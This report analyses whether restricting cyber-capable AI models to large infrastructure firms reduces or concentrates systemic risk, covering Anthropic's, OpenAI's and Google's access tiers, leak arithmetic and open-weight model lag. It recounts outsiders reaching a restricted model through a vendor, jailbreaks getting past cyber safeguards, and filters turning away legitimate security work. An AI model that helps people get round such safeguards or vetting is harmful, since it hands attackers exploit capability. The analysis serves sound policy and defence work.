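# Giving cyber-capable AI only to large infrastructure firms: does it reduce systemic risk or concentrate it?

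## The question and the ideas it rests on

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find and exploit software flaws well enough to matter to both attackers and defenders. Since spring 2026, the developers of the strongest such models have restricted access, letting only selected organisations use a model, or use it without its usual safeguards. Many of those organisations are infrastructure firms, meaning cloud providers, operating-system vendors and other companies whose software or services very many others depend on.

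The question arises when a developer learns that its new model can find ways into software that nearly everyone runs, and must decide who may use the model. If it sells the model to anyone, criminals get it as soon as hospitals do. If it withholds the model, the flaws remain until someone else's model finds them. Giving it only to the firms that write and run the shared software lets them fix the flaws first. It also gives a new advantage to companies whose failure would already hurt everyone, and security specialists disagree about whether this makes a very large failure more or less likely.

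The choice became a real one on 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and kept it off general sale. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI runs a similar programme, according to *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a July report by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system.

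The aim is to give selected defenders a head start by letting them use a capability before attackers have an equal one. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, called the programme "really necessary" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The same article, whose writer discloses that their fiancé works at Anthropic, argued that the arrangement centralises power and risk, since thieves now had far more reason to steal the model. Both positions depend on what happens between the discovery of a software flaw and its repair.

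### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can attack. An exploit is the code or method used to attack it, and a patch is the update that removes it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch yet. Copy Fail, a flaw from 2026, went from private report to mass patching in under eight weeks.

Copy Fail is a vulnerability in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, and it affected almost every mainstream version built since 2017. Anyone with an ordinary account on an affected machine could use it to take complete control. The security company Theori found it with an AI scanning tool. Xint Code, the Theori team behind the tool, says the scan took about an hour.

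AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws for both attackers and defenders, and the gain goes to whoever looks first. Discovery used to be slow work for a few specialists, which gave everybody a little protection. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, describes a search through OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. For under $20,000, they found a 27-year-old flaw that let a stranger crash machines remotely, along with several dozen lesser findings. Had a criminal group run the search first, nobody would have reported the flaw. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic and were describing their own product, but OpenBSD's maintainers have since patched the flaw, so its existence is not in doubt.

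Well-intentioned people who find a software flaw customarily tell the maintainers privately and give them time to fix it, often up to 90 days, before going public. Theori reported Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel, on 23 March, and the Linux developers committed a fix on 1 April. The public announcement came on 29 April, according to the timeline in UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). So the fix was publicly readable for 28 days while most people who needed it had not heard of the problem. A contributor to Openwall's security mailing list (2026) argued that the flaw was severe enough to have justified special handling with the distributions, the projects and companies that package Linux for users.

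Accounts differ on how ready the Linux distributions were. CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* reports that the major distributions issued patches before the announcement, while Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* reports that some major ones still had no updates. Planning around Tenable's account is more cautious, because a single late distribution leaves all its users exposed.

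A public patch helps attackers too. By comparing the code before and after, an attacker can see where the flaw was and write an exploit that works against anyone who has not yet installed the update. That used to take an expert days or weeks. A formal warning the ESRB issued in June, *systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), puts the time with the newest models at minutes or hours. *MAD Bugs* (2026), by the security firm Calif, gives an example. On 26 March the maintainers of FreeBSD, another operating system, published an advisory about a flaw that an Anthropic researcher had found with Claude. Three days later Calif asked Claude for an exploit and had a working one in about eight hours.

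Carlini and colleagues mention that an outside company had exploited the same FreeBSD flaw with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, though with human guidance. For some patched flaws, withholding the newest model, Mythos Preview, therefore removes much less capability than it seems to. Mythos Preview was more reliable and independent, however. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already patched, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say that writing exploits worried them most before release, more than finding flaws did. Exploit writing also helps defenders, since a working exploit proves that a flaw deserves urgent repair, but most of the time saved goes to attackers.

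Then someone has to write the patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. AI can draft and test patches quickly, but people still check the reports. As of 7 April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. That was only weeks into the work, so the figure reflects how many potential vulnerabilities were found at the start more than how fast maintainers can patch them.

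Installation is slower still. CyberScoop counted hundreds of further public exploits for Copy Fail within five days of the announcement, though most were copies of the original. Attackers were already using the flaw, and the US government gave its civilian agencies until 15 May (Borecraft, 2026) to install the fix, which was 16 days after the announcement and 44 days after the fix. The damage was limited because attackers needed some access to a machine before they could use Copy Fail. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to delay installing updates. They must test an update before trusting a critical system to it, they cannot switch services off at will, and some of their systems are too old to patch easily. A model that writes code faster does little to remove these causes of delay.

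Two long-running measures show how little time defenders have to fix software flaws. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures the time from a patch's publication to the first known attack on the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average as 63 days in 2018. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts it at about minus seven days in 2025, meaning that, on average, attacks began before a patch existed. The blogger xm4ch1ne (2026), in *The find-fix asymmetry*, compares this with the time organisations take to repair serious web flaws, which has stayed between roughly 48 and 76 days.

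The two series count different flaws, so subtracting one from the other does not give an exposure time. AI did not cause most of the fall either. Kutscher, who works at Mandiant, does not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Only 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated began with an exploit. Another 11% began with phone calls that tricked staff into granting access, which restricting a model that writes exploits would not prevent.

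Both Anthropic's researchers and the ESRB expect AI to favour defenders in the long run. Over the next few years, the ESRB expects attackers to gain more, while Anthropic's researchers say only that attackers could, if developers release models carelessly. Restricted access is an attempt to keep the discovery stage in defenders' hands during that period.

### Four kinds of trouble

Misuse risk is the expected harm from people who use a model to attack others. We can estimate it by multiplying each possible attacker's chance of a successful attack by the damage the attack would do, then adding up the results. The most direct argument for restriction is that fewer attackers would have the model, which makes the total smaller.

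Systemic risk is the risk of a loss large enough to impair a whole system, such as payments or the internet, rather than just one firm. Bateman et al. note that "systemic cyber risk" has no widely accepted definition, and that the large outages they reviewed had so far proved mostly manageable. For finance, ESRB (2020) offers a usable test, under which a cyber incident becomes systemic when it impairs key economic functions, causes significant financial losses and undermines confidence. A week without card payments would be systemic, while the emptying of ten thousand bank accounts would be serious misuse but probably not a systemic event. The ESRB's members raised their rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March 2026 to "severe" in June, according to *ESRB*, a bulletin from the law firm CMS.

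Correlated failure means many organisations failing together from a common cause. One possible cause is a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops everything that relies on it. Copy Fail had no single point of failure, because attackers had to break into each Linux server separately and owners could patch each one separately. The common cause was the flaw the servers shared. A clearing house that settles payments for every bank in a country is a single point of failure even if no one else uses its software. Variety in software helps against a shared flaw, but only a working substitute helps when the clearing house stops.

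### Average loss and worst loss

Suppose 100 banks each run their own separate system, and each system has a 1% chance of going down in a given year, independently of the rest. Now suppose instead that all 100 rent one shared system from a single supplier, and that this system has a 1% chance of going down. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic carries over. The expected number of failed banks is the sum of each bank's own chance of failing:

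$$E[N] = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_{100} = 100 \times 0.01 = 1$$

An average of one bank fails a year in both cases, because the average doesn't depend on whether the failures happen together. But the worst cases are very different. With separate systems, the chance that ten or more banks fail in the same year is about 1 in 13 million. With the shared system, no bank fails in 99 years out of 100, and all 100 fail in the remaining year.

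Separate and shared systems lead to the same average number of failed banks, but harm doesn't grow in proportion to that number. When one bank stops, its customers can often pay through another, which is impossible if every bank stops at once. According to the ESRB's July report, the stability of the real financial system depends on attacks rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping. Suppose each failed bank causes 1 unit of harm, and any year with ten or more failures causes a further 1,000 because payments seize up. The average harm is then almost exactly 1 with separate systems and 11 with the shared system.

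Most economies fall between these extremes. Suppose 50 banks use the supplier's system, 50 run their own, and every system has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The average is again one failure a year, and the main danger is that the supplier's 50 customers go down together. The supplier then gets early access to a cyber-capable model and repairs enough flaws to halve its chance of failure to 0.5%. If no bank switches systems, this is a clear gain, because the average drops to 0.75 failures a year and the 50-bank outage becomes half as likely.

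But suppose the other 50 banks move to the supplier because it is now safer than they are. The average drops further, to 0.5. The chance of a mass outage is still half what it was, but an outage now takes down all 100 banks, which practically never happened in the old mixture. Supporters of restricted access can correctly point to the halved probability, and critics to the doubled size. If the supplier's new privileges also made it a more attractive target, its chance of failure could climb back towards 1%, and the critics would then have the stronger case.

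Four quantities decide which of these stories a real programme resembles:

- How many attackers gain the capability, and how soon. Stamos guessed in April that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, would match the leading ones at finding bugs in about six months. The ESRB's June warning expects attackers to get comparable models eventually, through leaks, theft, open access or their own development.
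- How fast shared software gets fixed. The clock should run until organisations have installed the patch, since attackers can use its publication as a guide.
- How many organisations fail together when an attack or a bad update gets through. This depends heavily on how many of them run the same software, a condition known as monoculture.
- How much depends on one supplier. The supplier may be a cloud provider or a security vendor, and it may also be the AI developer, which the June warning counts among the concentrations it worries about.

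A programme can improve one of these while worsening another. The June warning describes financial institutions facing so many critical patches at once that they must either stay exposed or cut back on testing. Less testing gets the software fixed sooner but makes it more likely that one faulty patch stops many institutions on the same day.

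## How restricted access programmes work

Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing itself, and most of them supply technology that many other organisations use. The launch announcement of April 2026 lists twelve names, including Anthropic. Apple, Google and Microsoft make the operating systems on most of the world's phones and PCs, and the Linux Foundation supports Linux. Amazon Web Services rents computing to a large share of the internet. Cisco, Broadcom and Nvidia make the underlying hardware, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and JPMorganChase is the only bank. The announcement did not name the 40 or so other organisations that Anthropic admitted at the same time.

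### Project Glasswing from April to June

Members were to use Claude Mythos Preview to test their own software. The model could search source code for flaws, probe finished programs without seeing the source, or carry out a penetration test, a practice attack authorised by the system's owner. The 40 further organisations could also scan open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, an average of about $2 million each for the first 50 or so organisations, and gave $4 million in cash to open-source groups. After the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens (short chunks of text) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it wrote.

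By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, but Anthropic still would not sell the model generally because, it said, no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of a model this capable. Instead, on 2 June it gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, which the first group had mostly lacked, and many vendors whose code other organisations build on. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

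Anthropic said that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This was not a formal threshold, and Anthropic did not explain how it reached the figure, but it still shows that the company was selecting for firms whose software many people depend on. A large hospital serves far fewer than 100 million people, but a firm whose records software runs in thousands of hospitals might reach that many. Each new member also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

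### Why infrastructure firms come first

Policy researchers set out the reasoning in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed, under the name of differential access. Developers shape who can use a model's hacking abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. A developer first tests the model on a scale that runs from no skill to the skill of a well-resourced state. A model that is an expert at one kind of task and an apprentice at the rest is treated as an expert.

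With a weak model, the developer should promote access by releasing it openly and helping defenders adopt it, since attackers already have similar tools. With a stronger model, it should manage access by vetting users and applying fewer safeguards to the more trusted ones. Deny by default is for models that could give a small criminal gang the abilities of a state, and it limits access to a few defenders.

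The order in which defenders get access depends on their criticality (how much of society relies on them) and their maturity (how well they can protect and use the model). Keystone defenders, such as operating-system vendors, cloud providers and big security companies, rank high on both. Low-maturity critical actors, which include many power and water companies, are just as essential but often lack the staff to use the model well, so they need help along with access. Force multipliers, such as independent security researchers, are not critical themselves but find flaws in widely used software.

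The argument for keystone defenders is mostly about scale. When an operating-system vendor fixes a flaw, the fix can reach every customer, whereas a bank that hardens its own network protects one bank. The vendor also has engineers who can use the model immediately, and its logins should be harder to steal. Its own security also matters more than most firms'. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in a routine update from SolarWinds, a maker of IT-management software, and about 18,000 organisations received it. Better security at that one company might have stopped this supply-chain attack, the term for an attack that reaches victims through a supplier they trust.

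Signs of criticality include a firm's market share and the number of businesses and governments that rely on it. A regulator would use the same facts to measure concentration risk. Differential access therefore deliberately favours concentrated suppliers, and it does not limit how many more customers then move to them, as the other 50 banks did in the earlier example.

### One model in two versions

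The April programme came close to denying access by default. Anthropic began to loosen it on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to the partners who already had Mythos Preview, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Apart from a suspension that the US government ordered that month, Anthropic has kept this pairing of a public and a restricted model since. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, have different safeguards, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that they are the same underlying model.

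Automated filters check Fable users' questions, and a weaker model answers any question about hacking or biology that they flag. In most applications, Claude Opus 4.8 answers the flagged cybersecurity questions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Vetted Mythos users meet fewer of these filters. Outside the sensitive subjects, the public loses very little. On one benchmark of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Both models cost $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the April price for Mythos Preview.

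The filters also block legitimate users. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research teams, said at the June launch that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 might turn away some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A security team trying to confirm a flaw in its own system types much the same request as an attacker would. The filter cannot easily tell them apart, so Anthropic checks the user instead.

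Anthropic offers restricted access through its Cyber Verification Program, which began in the spring with a single level of access. On 6 October it split the programme into three tiers and opened Mythos models to all of them. The lowest tier, Defense Access, is open to individuals. A bug bounty hunter, who earns rewards by reporting flaws, can apply with a passport and a selfie, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives a two-day target for decisions. By December 2026, Anthropic was no longer offering restricted access only to large infrastructure firms.

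The more dangerous permissions are much harder to get. Writing exploits, the ability that had most worried Anthropic's own researchers, requires the second tier, Red Team Access. Only organisations can apply, and they must background-check staff and show evidence of earlier security work. The third tier, Specialized Access, covers practice attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members into it. Entry is harder for new applicants, because Anthropic says that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation and that Defense Access suits most operators. Two similar power companies could therefore hold quite different permissions because only one joined Glasswing in June.

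### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), OpenAI created two tiers, Blue and Red, on 10 August, days after delaying its next model, Astra, because it had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. OpenAI has since released Astra with standard safeguards for ordinary customers.

OpenAI's general models have two layers of safeguards. A screen outside the model blocks suspicious requests, and the model's own training leads it to refuse some requests that the screen lets through. At the August launch, Blue removed the screen. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separate model that OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialised tasks.

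OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with the outer screen and 2.0% without it, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Nearly all of the increase on these requests came from the extra training rather than from removing the screen.

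That test measures how readily a model complies with requests more than how skilled it is. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat the general model at turning known flaws into working exploits, but scored lower on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to its sometimes writing shorter reports. In August, at least, much of what OpenAI was restricting was compliance, since the general model, which everyone could use, already had most of the ability. An attacker who found a way round the general model's refusals would therefore not be far behind a vetted user.

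The gap has probably widened since. On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth cybersecurity model of the year, which it says outperforms its general GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026) reported that it went first to a small group of approved Red customers, with the rest to follow over the coming weeks. The software directory TrustList, in *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), lists it at $20 and $100 per million tokens, two and a half times the price of Mythos 5.2.

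OpenAI now gives Blue members fewer refusals only on older general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. On the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, they face the same safeguards as the public, according to OpenAI. Only Red membership lifts those safeguards, and individuals cannot apply for it. The two companies' terms at the end of November 2026 were as follows.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers | Main conditions |
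|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Identity check, multi-factor login |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised practice attacks, writing exploits | Up to 75 users, background checks, evidence of past security work |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Practice attacks on critical systems, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 users, a review involving the US government |
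| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Standard safeguards on the newest models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | Case-by-case approval |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red members | Finding flaws and proving that attackers could use them | Separate approval, verified security set-up |

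Google runs a similar scheme, the Fairwind Program, for selected cloud customers, government agencies and security companies. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes early access for "high-priority defenders" such as healthcare and telecommunications providers, some of whom can use Google's cybersecurity models inside CodeMender, its tool for finding and patching flaws. Shao reported that by November Google was also offering vetted defenders its most advanced model, Gemini 4 Argon, without the cybersecurity guardrails. Google also belongs to Anthropic's rival programme and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud.

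### What members receive

Members use a model by sending requests to servers that the developer or a cloud provider runs. The model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on those servers, so the developer can cut off a member's access immediately. It could not do this with an open-weight model.

Providers also monitor and limit how members use the models. By default, Anthropic stores what Mythos users send and receive for 30 days to check for misuse, though some customers are exempt. It also requires human review of alerts from its automated checks. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support that review, so most Bedrock customers cannot join the Cyber Verification Program there. If an upper-tier organisation adds more people than its limit allows, all its teams on Anthropic's developer platform lose the extra permissions until it is back under the limit. OpenAI accepts requests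 to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses.

Anthropic and OpenAI limit ordinary members to work on systems the members own or have permission to test, and bar them from passing their access on to customers. Security companies that want to use the models for clients need separate approval. In June, OpenAI opened a partner programme that lets these companies build GPT-5.5 with relaxed safeguards into what they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

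Anthropic followed in August with a version that keeps the customer further from the model. A partner's product runs Mythos 5 in the background for one fixed task, and the customer receives only the result, such as a suggested patch, so they cannot ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour comes from direct access, because a malicious user can then try to steer the model. That seems right, and it makes this the most promising route for a school or small hospital that could never pass the vetting itself. This route also gives them another reason to depend on a large security vendor, and the vendor another reason to depend on Anthropic.

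### Who decides

The developers decide who gets access. In the two months after the April launch, organisations lobbied Anthropic privately for Mythos Preview, and Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI the industry's "kingmakers". Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days.

OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last criterion is similar to criticality and favours firms with many customers. Buying other OpenAI products does not guarantee a place.

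The US government is the only outside party with a regular role in the process. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with Anthropic, so a European clearing house would need to pass a review involving the US government to test its own payment systems at that level. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be the best place for this kind of work. Eight months later, Anthropic and OpenAI were still handling the applications themselves.

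## How far restriction keeps the capability from attackers

The misuse that restriction prevents depends on how many attackers it shuts out, how much more harm each would have done with the model, and how many months the shut-out lasts. If N, u and T stand for these quantities, the rough sum is:

$$\text{misuse prevented} = N \times u \times T$$

Suppose 1,000 criminal groups would each do $50,000 more damage a month with a restricted model than with the best model they can download. Keeping the restricted model from them for six months would prevent $300 million of damage. If downloadable models improved until the difference was only $10,000 a month, six months of restriction would prevent $60 million. These figures are invented, but any estimate of the damage prevented should likewise count only what the restricted model adds to the tools attackers already have.

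The number of attackers that restriction keeps out is hard to estimate, because a serious attacker has little reason to apply for access and be turned down. That number also falls whenever an attacker gets hold of someone else's access.

### Leaks

Every organisation that Anthropic or OpenAI admits is another place from which access could leak. Suppose each holder has a chance p of leaking access in a given year, and that one holder's leak has no bearing on another's. A single holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, two holders both do so with probability (1 − p)², and all n do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case at least one of them leaks:

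$$P(\text{at least one leak}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

In the table, p is 1% a year. The rows roughly match the named launch group of Project Glasswing, everyone Anthropic admitted in April, and the total after June.

| Holders | One year, independent leaks | Six months, independent leaks | One year, leaks cluster in bad years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 6% | 7% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% | 10% |
| 200 | 87% | 63% | 10% |

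The six-month column matters because a head start may not last a whole year. The last column drops the assumption that leaks are independent, which is doubtful because holders share contractors, cloud services and software. It keeps each holder's average chance of leaking at 1% a year but concentrates the risk in one year in ten, when every holder has a 10% chance. The chance of any leak then never goes above 10%, however many organisations join, but in the bad year about 20 of the 200 holders leak. If leaks are correlated, the simple formula therefore overstates the chance of any leak and understates the chance of many at once.

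Holders also differ in how careful they are. One holder with a 20% chance of leaking adds slightly more risk than 200 holders with a 0.1% chance each, so a programme can admit many more holders without adding much risk if it excludes careless ones.

Nobody knows the true value of p, but an early incident suggests that 1% is too low. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that a small group of outsiders, who met in a private online channel, got access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. They got in through an outside vendor's environment, apparently with help from a contractor who worked with Anthropic. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems. The group reportedly described its motive as curiosity. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's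 AI model Mythos* (2026) reports that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access when Bloomberg broke the story two weeks after the launch.

If each of 50 holders has a 1% chance of a leak per year, the chance of a leak on any given day is about 1 in 700. A leak on the first day suggests a much higher rate, at least around a launch, when curiosity about a new model peaks. The estimate also counts only members, but the weak point was a vendor. Information from an earlier breach at a different company helped the group, so the risks were linked.

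David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the member companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". If so, n should count people rather than organisations. Five thousand people with a 1 in 10,000 chance each give the same 39% chance of a leak as 50 organisations at 1% each. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in. That is a guess, but it is hard to dismiss because hobbyists got in so easily.

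The developer can cut off such an intruder, as it can any member, or refuse more of a suspicious account's requests. OpenAI already refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, according to its *Path to Astra*. But the developer has to notice the intruder first. Anthropic said in April that it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access, so it may have learned of the group from journalists.

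Stolen weights are much worse because a thief could copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model on private machines, and nobody could recall the copies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes the same problem with open-weight releases in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026.

But members of the access programmes never hold the weights. Suppose three companies store them, the developer and two cloud providers, and each has a 1% chance a year of having them stolen. The chance of a theft is then about 3% a year. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's June expansion raised the yearly chance of an access leak from 39% to 87% but did not change the chance of weight theft, so a larger membership mostly adds leaks that the developer can stop.

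Since June, attackers have also been able to use the filtered models on public sale. Anyone who finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, doesn't need a member's leaked login. In OpenAI's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a big improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%, but about one in twelve still got through.

### What the best models add

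The best closed models have their largest advantage against well-defended targets. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded all 12 times, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

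AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A real bank would be harder to break into. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is still striking because that model was OpenAI's best only months earlier.

The newest models add much less against weak targets. The Last Ones, an older AISI simulation, is a 32-step attack on a small, poorly defended company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it in April. By the summer, four publicly released closed models had also finished it.

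Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has also finished The Last Ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which UK AISI wrote in July with its US counterpart, CAISI, reports that the model finished in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven out of ten for the best closed models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best closed models reached step 28.5.

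Restricting the newest model mainly protects organisations that already have good defences, since an attacker with a free model can sometimes get into a neglected network anyway. For systemic risk this counts in favour of restriction, because clearing houses and large cloud providers tend to be among the better-defended targets, but restriction does much less to protect a small hospital.

Attackers with weaker models can make up part of the difference by trying again. In *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026), Albert Ziegler of XBOW, which tests software security with AI, said that cheaper models can now overtake the leading ones because users can afford to run them for longer. Half a year earlier, he said, an open model would have got lost on a long task.

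The leak formula also applies to repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of at least one success, about what the best closed models achieved in one attempt. Ten attempts are also affordable. AISI estimated that a long run on The Last Ones cost $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a real network, though, every failed attempt risks setting off an alarm.

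Repeated attempts also can't help with a task that a model never manages, and in July that included writing complete exploits. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, and scores how far it gets towards a working exploit for each. Kimi K3 scored 32%, mostly or entirely for intermediate steps. It never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the best closed models did so in about 20 of the 41 tasks. Zero successes in 41 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, which is still far below the closed models' rate.

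In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failures much better than earlier open models. The model still had no verified successes on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware.

By October, open models could write working exploits, at least when a published fix showed where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) calls the work a controlled test and reports that Firefox has over 200 million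 users.

Firefox and Chrome use different engines, so the result does not show how GLM-5.3 would have done on ExploitBench. Still, it shows that restricting the best model gives little protection against attackers who work from published fixes, as Calif's FreeBSD exploit had already suggested in March. Restriction gives more protection against attacks on flaws that nobody has reported yet.

A restriction is also less effective if a rival developer offers the same ability. Within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, slightly above Mythos Preview's 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's previous model had scored 52.4%. From then on, keeping this level of skill from attackers depended as much on OpenAI's safeguards as on Anthropic's choice of partners.

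### How long the head start lasts

T is the easiest of the three quantities to measure. Researchers take the best open-weight model, find the earlier closed model that performs about as well, and count the months between their releases. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on short hacking tasks. In simulated networks, it did about as well as one released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

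Lee and Barry (2026) combined several cyber tests into one index for the research group Epoch AI. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, they found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the leading models in October. Open models were closer in general ability, with an average lag of about four months as of May, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

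Eight days after Lee and Barry published their estimate, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it released the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matches Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners in June. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the interval between the two models at about four and a half months.

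| Tests | Best open-weight model tested | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Several | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4.5 |

The December result rests on few attempts. On a small network with up-to-date antivirus software, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack three times out of ten and Mythos 5 twice. When the models had to start from outside, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did. With results this close, ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. Both failed all 12 attempts at Zero Energy. AISI did not test exploit writing, where the open models had been furthest behind in July, so the lag for that skill may well be longer.

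Moonshot said it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities before release, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model still matched Mythos 5 in these simulations and refused none of AISI's tasks. The curbs may have affected exploit writing more, but that is a guess until someone tests it.

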